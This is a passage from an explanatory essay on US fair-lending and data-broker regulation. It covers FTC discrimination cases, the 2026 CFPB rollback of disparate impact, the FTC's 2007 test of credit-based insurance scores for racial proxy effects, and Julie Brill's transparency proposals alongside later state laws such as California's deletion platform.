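The FTC went further than "may also apply" in October 2022, when it accused Passport Automotive, a group of car dealerships in the Washington area, of charging Black and Latino customers more. Passport normally added two percentage points to the interest rate on a car loan, but its dealerships could reduce or waive that markup. The FTC alleged that Black customers paid on average about $291 more in interest than white customers, and Latino customers about $235 more, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC settles action against D.C.-area auto dealer group over illegal fees* (2022).

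The FTC's earlier mortgage cases had also involved discretionary pricing, which ECOA covered. The separate count of "unfair discrimination" under Section 5 was new. The FTC also alleged that Passport charged extra fees 24 percent more often to Black customers and 42 percent more often to Latino customers. Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm, noted that the FTC had not specifically alleged that these fees were part of the credit. Section 5 could therefore apply to fees that ECOA might not cover.

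The law firm Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness* reports that the commissioners voted 4–1 for the settlement, with Noah Phillips dissenting and Christine Wilson dissenting in part. Phillips accepted the ECOA claim and objected to only one of the four counts, according to Auto Remarketing's *Dissent over FTC action against dealer group questions ‘unfairness jurisdiction’*. Section 5 is difficult to use this way because its unfairness test has no list of protected traits, as ECOA does, and doesn't specify when an unintended effect on one group becomes unlawful.

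Passport settled, so no court ruled on the theory, and the FTC has been sending Passport's customers more than $3.3 million. The CFPB had also told its examiners in 2022 to treat discrimination as an unfair practice across consumer finance. A federal court in Texas rejected that policy in September 2023. The ruling concerned a statute that defines unfairness in nearly the same words as the FTC's own statute, though it did not bind the FTC.

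The Rite Aid case of December 2023 was closer to Brill's concerns because it involved an algorithm. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

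In the Rite Aid case, the FTC treated the failure to take reasonable precautions as the unfair practice, and racial disparity as part of the harm. This approach fits the unfairness test more easily, because being wrongly accused of theft injures a person of any race. It would be much less useful against an accurate model. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the ban now matters mainly as a precedent for other settlements.

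### Disparate impact since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The CFPB, which writes Regulation B for most lenders, followed with a final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule removed wording about an "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB had never before taken the position that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

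The CFPB based its argument on the wording of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will agree. The rule had an effective date of July 21, 2026.

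The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. The ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, and no longer on encouraging statements aimed at particular groups, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that advertises to one group therefore faces even less legal risk under ECOA than it did in 2016.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which is representing the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither suit appeared to have produced a ruling by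 early December.

The law that applies to the lender with the zip-code rule now depends on the loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act still applies to home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. For a car loan or a credit card, a borrower may have to rely on state law. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

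New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could often avoid that conflict by using a better predictor than a zip code, such as an applicant's own repayment record. The conflict is harder to avoid when the most accurate predictor also excludes the most minority borrowers.

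## Brill's proposals for transparency and accountability

Brill's proposals had a precedent in the studies of credit scores that Congress ordered from the FTC and the Federal Reserve in 2003. The agencies had to find out how the scores affected different groups of people, whether they acted as proxies for race and other protected traits, and whether other scores could predict as well with smaller gaps between groups. In 2007 the FTC reported on the scores that insurers use, and the Federal Reserve reported on those that lenders use. Brill told the 2014 workshop that the results had resolved some concerns and left both consumers and companies better off.

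### How to test a score for proxies

The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) examined car insurance policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. Five insurers with 27 percent of the market supplied the data. Insurers do not record their customers' race, so agency economists added it using Social Security records, census data and Hispanic surname matching.

The scores predicted claims. Insurers paid out 1.7 times as much in property damage claims for drivers in the lowest tenth of scores as for drivers in the highest tenth, even after allowing for age, driving history and other standard factors. The FTC could not establish why. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, or people short of money may claim for small repairs that others pay for themselves. Scores also differed by race. The lowest tenth included 26 percent of African Americans and 19 percent of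 Hispanics.

Neither finding shows that a score is a proxy. A score can act as one because insurers leave race out of their models. Suppose a group with low scores also has high claims for a reason unrelated to credit, such as living where car theft is common. The model will then attribute those claims to the low scores and overstate how well the score predicts claims.

The economists first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial, ethnic and income group. Drivers with lower scores generally cost insurers more in every group, which would not happen if the scores worked only as a proxy for race, ethnicity or income.

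Next, the economists compared the groups' average claims without using scores, to check whether there was a difference for scores to stand in for. Insurers paid about the same on average for African American and white drivers' damage to other people's property. For African Americans, they paid 43 percent more for collision damage to the drivers' own cars and 63 percent more for theft and similar losses, though the FTC warned that it lacked a good measure of local theft risk.

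Finally, the economists added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model that included scores. If scores had been standing in for race, their effect should have shrunk. For collision damage, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores had been 2.03 times as costly as those in the highest tenth, and this ratio fell to 1.93. The ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.74 for theft and similar losses, but did not fall for property damage.

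The FTC then calculated how much the use of scores changed each group's average predicted claims:

| | Score effect estimated without race and income | Score effect estimated with race and income | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | +10.0% | +8.9% | 1.1 |
| Hispanics | +4.2% | +3.5% | 0.7 |
| Non-Hispanic whites | −1.6% | −1.4% | 0.2 |
| Asians | −4.9% | −4.8% | 0.1 |

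The proxy effect, shown in the last column, made up about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. Some ordinary pricing factors, such as how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar proxy effects.

Most of the increase was therefore not a proxy effect, but it could still raise premiums. The FTC looked for a less harmful method that would work as well, which is also a question in disparate impact cases. It built one score from 15 of 180 credit history variables, another while controlling for race, and a third using only white customers. All three predicted claims about equally well, and the gaps between Black and white drivers stayed nearly the same.

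The economists also tried favouring variables that revealed little about race, which removed every variable directly measuring late payments. The share of African Americans in the lowest tenth fell from 27 to 14 percent, but the score became much worse at predicting claims. The FTC concluded that no suitable alternative was readily available, though someone might still build one. Leibowitz voted to release the report but called its results "no cause for celebration" (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, 2007).

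### The dissent, and what Brill made of the results

Harbour (2007) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* that the FTC had relied on data that insurers volunteered, although it had the power to demand more. The records did not show which company they came from, so nobody could check how the insurers had chosen them. Poor and minority drivers were also under-represented, so the economists had to give their records more weight. Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be larger. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) complained that the industry had "handpicked" the data.

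Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras*, replied that insurers had no racial data and so could not have manipulated the sample by race. They added that the Texas insurance regulator had used its legal powers to collect data and had reached similar conclusions. This answers the suspicion of deliberate manipulation well. But the Texas findings they cited were that people with low scores had higher claims and that African Americans and Hispanics had lower scores. They did not cite a Texas estimate of the proxy effect, which was the figure Harbour doubted.

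In her 2014 workshop remarks, Brill said the scores "largely" did not serve as proxies for race or ethnicity, and a footnote recorded the small effect for African Americans and Hispanics. Five months later, at New York University, she said the FTC had found that the scores "did not serve as a proxy for characteristics such as race or sex". This overstated the FTC's findings, because the agency had measured a small racial effect and had not tested for sex, which most insurers could already use directly in setting premiums. The Federal Reserve found that credit scores used in lending were not proxies for sex. Its study matched 300,000 credit files with Social Security records, according to Wu (2010).

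### Why the method "doesn't scale"

The FTC took nearly four years to study one type of score, and by the time it published the study, the policies in its sample were about six years old. In 2014 Brill urged federal agencies to put serious resources into studying alternative scores. In 2015 she stressed that they could never study all of them, saying the approach "doesn't scale", a phrase she borrowed from software engineers.

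Brill's main message at New York University was that the data going into an algorithm and the results coming out can matter more to consumers than the algorithm itself. She did not think publishing the algorithms would have solved the problem. A person can dispute a wrong address or a refused application, but can do little with a list of statistical weights.

In a December 2015 keynote, *Transparency, Trust, and Consumer Protection in a Complex World*, Brill argued that even if outsiders could look inside hundreds of scoring algorithms, they might learn only which facts each one used and how much weight it gave them. These details could be so abstract, and change so quickly, that they would reveal little about how companies used the scores or whether the scores had discriminatory effects.

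The insurance score that the FTC built for its 2007 study is a good example. One variable gave drivers a better score for having been late on a particular kind of account, because another variable already penalised late payments in general and lateness on that kind of account was a weaker sign of risk. A consumer who saw only the first variable might conclude that missing a payment would help her. She also could not have learned from the list of variables that the score put 27 percent of African Americans in the lowest tenth, which the economists found by running the score on real people.

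How a model works still matters once a test finds a problem. The FTC could not have looked for a fairer score without knowing which variables produced the gaps. Brill's point therefore applies better to what companies should tell consumers than to what regulators should be able to inspect.

She concluded that testing the effects was more promising but difficult, because an advertising network may know a person only by an email address or a device number. The network could guess the person's race from the apps they use, but such guesses are a poor basis for a test. The FTC had obtained racial data from the Social Security Administration, which an ordinary company cannot do. Academics had tested some advertising systems from the outside, but this took considerable work.

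### Reclaim Your Name

In June 2013 Brill proposed "Reclaim Your Name", an initiative to give consumers more control over their data. It would let people find out how data brokers collected and used information, see what brokers held on them, and refuse its use for marketing. They could also correct errors in data used for important decisions, such as those on credit or jobs. Brokers that took part would offer clearer information and stronger choices for sensitive data, such as data on health, finances or sexual orientation.

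Brill wanted the industry to put all of this in one online portal. Some brokers already let people see or correct part of their data, but most consumers had never heard of the brokers, so she thought these rights gave only "the illusion of transparency". The day before her speech, Acxiom had announced that it would open its files to consumers. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Acxiom's website, About the Data, showed people only portions of their marketing profiles.

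The portal was voluntary at first, but Brill wanted Congress to require brokers to let people see their data, correct it and opt out. The duties would depend on how sensitive the data was and how companies used it. By 2015 she was also asking for people to have the right to correct data used in fraud and identity checks.

### What she asked of companies and technologists

Brill asked data brokers to find out how their clients used profiles that sorted people by race, ethnicity or similar traits. She also wanted them to publish their findings, stop improper uses and set up systems to prevent new ones. At Columbia she extended this to the whole supply chain, asking brokers to examine their suppliers as well as their customers. Credit bureaus already have to check why a customer wants a report, but marketing brokers have less reason to ask because they could lose a sale if the intended use is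 improper.

Brill proposed that companies that used scores or analysed their own customers should test for discriminatory effects and correct any they found. She did not set out a standard method or say how large a difference would be acceptable. In *Remarks at PrivacyCon*, Brill (2016) described the Commission's 2016 report as a first step towards more specific guidance.

Brill wanted technologists to design tools that ordinary people could use, and to work out when an analysis was likely to exclude a group. In 2013 she had welcomed a proposal by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier for "algorithmists", licensed professionals with ethical duties over how an organisation handles data. But she warned the data scientists at Columbia that software alone probably could not achieve many of her goals for fair treatment.

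Brill wanted a law that would reveal how clients used brokers' profiles. She also thought legislation was necessary to hold careful companies and those that preferred to "remain in the shadows" to the same standards. *Privacy and Data Security in the Age of Big Data* (Brill, 2016), from the day before the Commission's report came out, repeated much of the December keynote but left out the keynote's call for legislation.

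### Can consumers manage so many controls?

Critics told Brill that people would own too many connected devices to manage the data from each, and that many had no screen on which to offer a choice. She replied that companies needed to be more creative, and that the "command centers" people were starting to use to run their household devices could also control where the data went. At PrivacyCon she compared privacy tools to cars, which are full of computers but still easy to drive.

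The comparison with cars has a weakness, because carmakers sell more cars by making them easy to drive, while a data broker that makes opting out easy has less data to sell. Brill said in the December keynote that people would not suddenly be able to keep track of hundreds of streams of data, and she told several audiences that transparency was not the whole answer.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued more broadly in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even well-informed people cannot judge the risks of each disclosure, because harm often comes from combining pieces of data later. A central portal helps with part of this problem by letting someone tell every broker at once to stop selling her data, without judging each of them. Correcting errors is harder because she has to read every file and know which mistakes matter.

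Other scholars doubted that seeing a system gives people any power over it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that disclosure can leave individuals with the burden of finding a problem and no means of fixing it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They proposed cryptographic methods that would let a company prove it had applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret. These methods would catch a lender that secretly made exceptions, but a rule applied equally can still have a disparate impact, so the lender would also have to test its results.

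### Regulating use or limiting collection

Some critics wanted the law to restrict harmful uses of data but not its collection. They argued that nobody can know in advance which data will be useful, and that merely holding data harms no one. At Columbia, Brill agreed that companies should examine the risks of each use, but she did not want to rely entirely on such assessments.

Brill said consumers could not know which uses were permitted unless legislation or something equally public listed them. Stored data also attracts hackers, and collecting less of it leaves less for them to steal. Companies can also infer things about people that those people would want to control, even if nobody acts on the inferences. She cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that some firms inferred whether people were obese from facts such as their cars and cable television subscriptions.

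The two sides were closer than this suggests. The FCRA, which Brill admired, is a public statute that mostly regulates data by its use and lists the permitted uses. Her own proposals also gave people stronger rights over data used in important decisions. The harder conflict is within her programme, because collecting as little data as possible can leave out the racial data needed to test for bias. One solution is for a separate body to hold the racial data and run the tests, much as the FTC did in 2007.

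### Self-review without a law

Brill argued that companies had a commercial reason to examine their own practices. Customers who discover a hidden practice may stop trusting a company, and she thought the truth would probably come out. This incentive is weaker for a data broker than for a shop or a phone maker, because the people in a broker's files are not its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. A company that tests its own scores may also produce evidence that someone can use against it in court.

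Brill argued that companies should start at once and that Congress should also act. The history of Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets users ask websites not to track them across the internet, supports her view that a law was needed. In 2013 she urged the standards body W3C to agree on how the setting would work. Browsers offered it, but most websites ignored it, and the W3C group closed in 2019. California later gave legal force to a similar signal, the Global Privacy Control. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid the state $1.2 million to settle a case that included an allegation that it had ignored this signal.

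### California's deletion system

In 2018, Vermont, where Brill had once worked, passed the first state law requiring data brokers to register. California followed with its own register and then, in 2023, passed the Delete Act, which comes closest to the portal she proposed. The state's privacy agency built a website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, and opened it to residents on January 1, 2026.

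A user confirms that she lives in California and enters details such as her name, date of birth, email addresses and phone numbers. Under the law, brokers had until August 1, 2026 to start processing requests. Each registered broker must check the platform at least every 45 days and delete any matching data from its records. It must also delete any new data it later acquires about her. A broker that ignores a request faces a penalty of $200 a day. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each broker every three years.

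DROP goes further than the marketing opt-out Brill proposed, because brokers have to delete the data. But it does not show people what a broker holds or let them correct it. Californians have separate rights to see and correct their data, but they generally have to exercise them one company at a time. The Delete Act also exempts data covered by the FCRA and data that a company collects directly from its own customers. It lets brokers keep what they need for purposes such as preventing fraud, so many of the fraud checks that worried Brill can continue.

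Deletion, unlike correction, also carries the risk that a scoring system will treat the missing record as a bad sign. In the 2007 study, a model that used scores rated drivers with no credit report about 6 percent riskier than a model without scores did. DROP does not remove credit reports, but other scoring systems could treat missing records the same way.

### Laws that require testing

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary. The audit examines results, as Brill preferred. This comparison is easier for employers than for an advertising network, because many employers already ask applicants their sex, race and ethnicity.

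The law leaves employers much room to decide whether it covers them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 that had posted audits. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside it.

Colorado passed a law in 2021 on the kind of scoring the FTC had studied. It forbids insurers to use outside data, including credit scores and shopping habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to check for such discrimination. The state applied detailed rules to life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. A racial gap breaks the law only if the harm is greater than the data's connection with insurance losses can justify, so a score like the one in the 2007 study might well be legal.

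### What federal law still lacks

Congress has not passed the data broker law Brill wanted. Outside the FCRA and laws for particular kinds of data, Americans have no federal right to see, correct or delete what brokers hold on them. Members of Congress have proposed a national deletion system like California's and an Algorithmic Accountability Act that would make large companies assess the effects of their automated decisions, but neither has become law. A 2024 statute stops brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia and other foreign adversaries, but it does not restrict sales to American lenders or insurers.

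No general federal law requires companies to test their scores for discriminatory effects. They have had less reason to do so voluntarily since federal agencies stopped relying on disparate impact in 2025.
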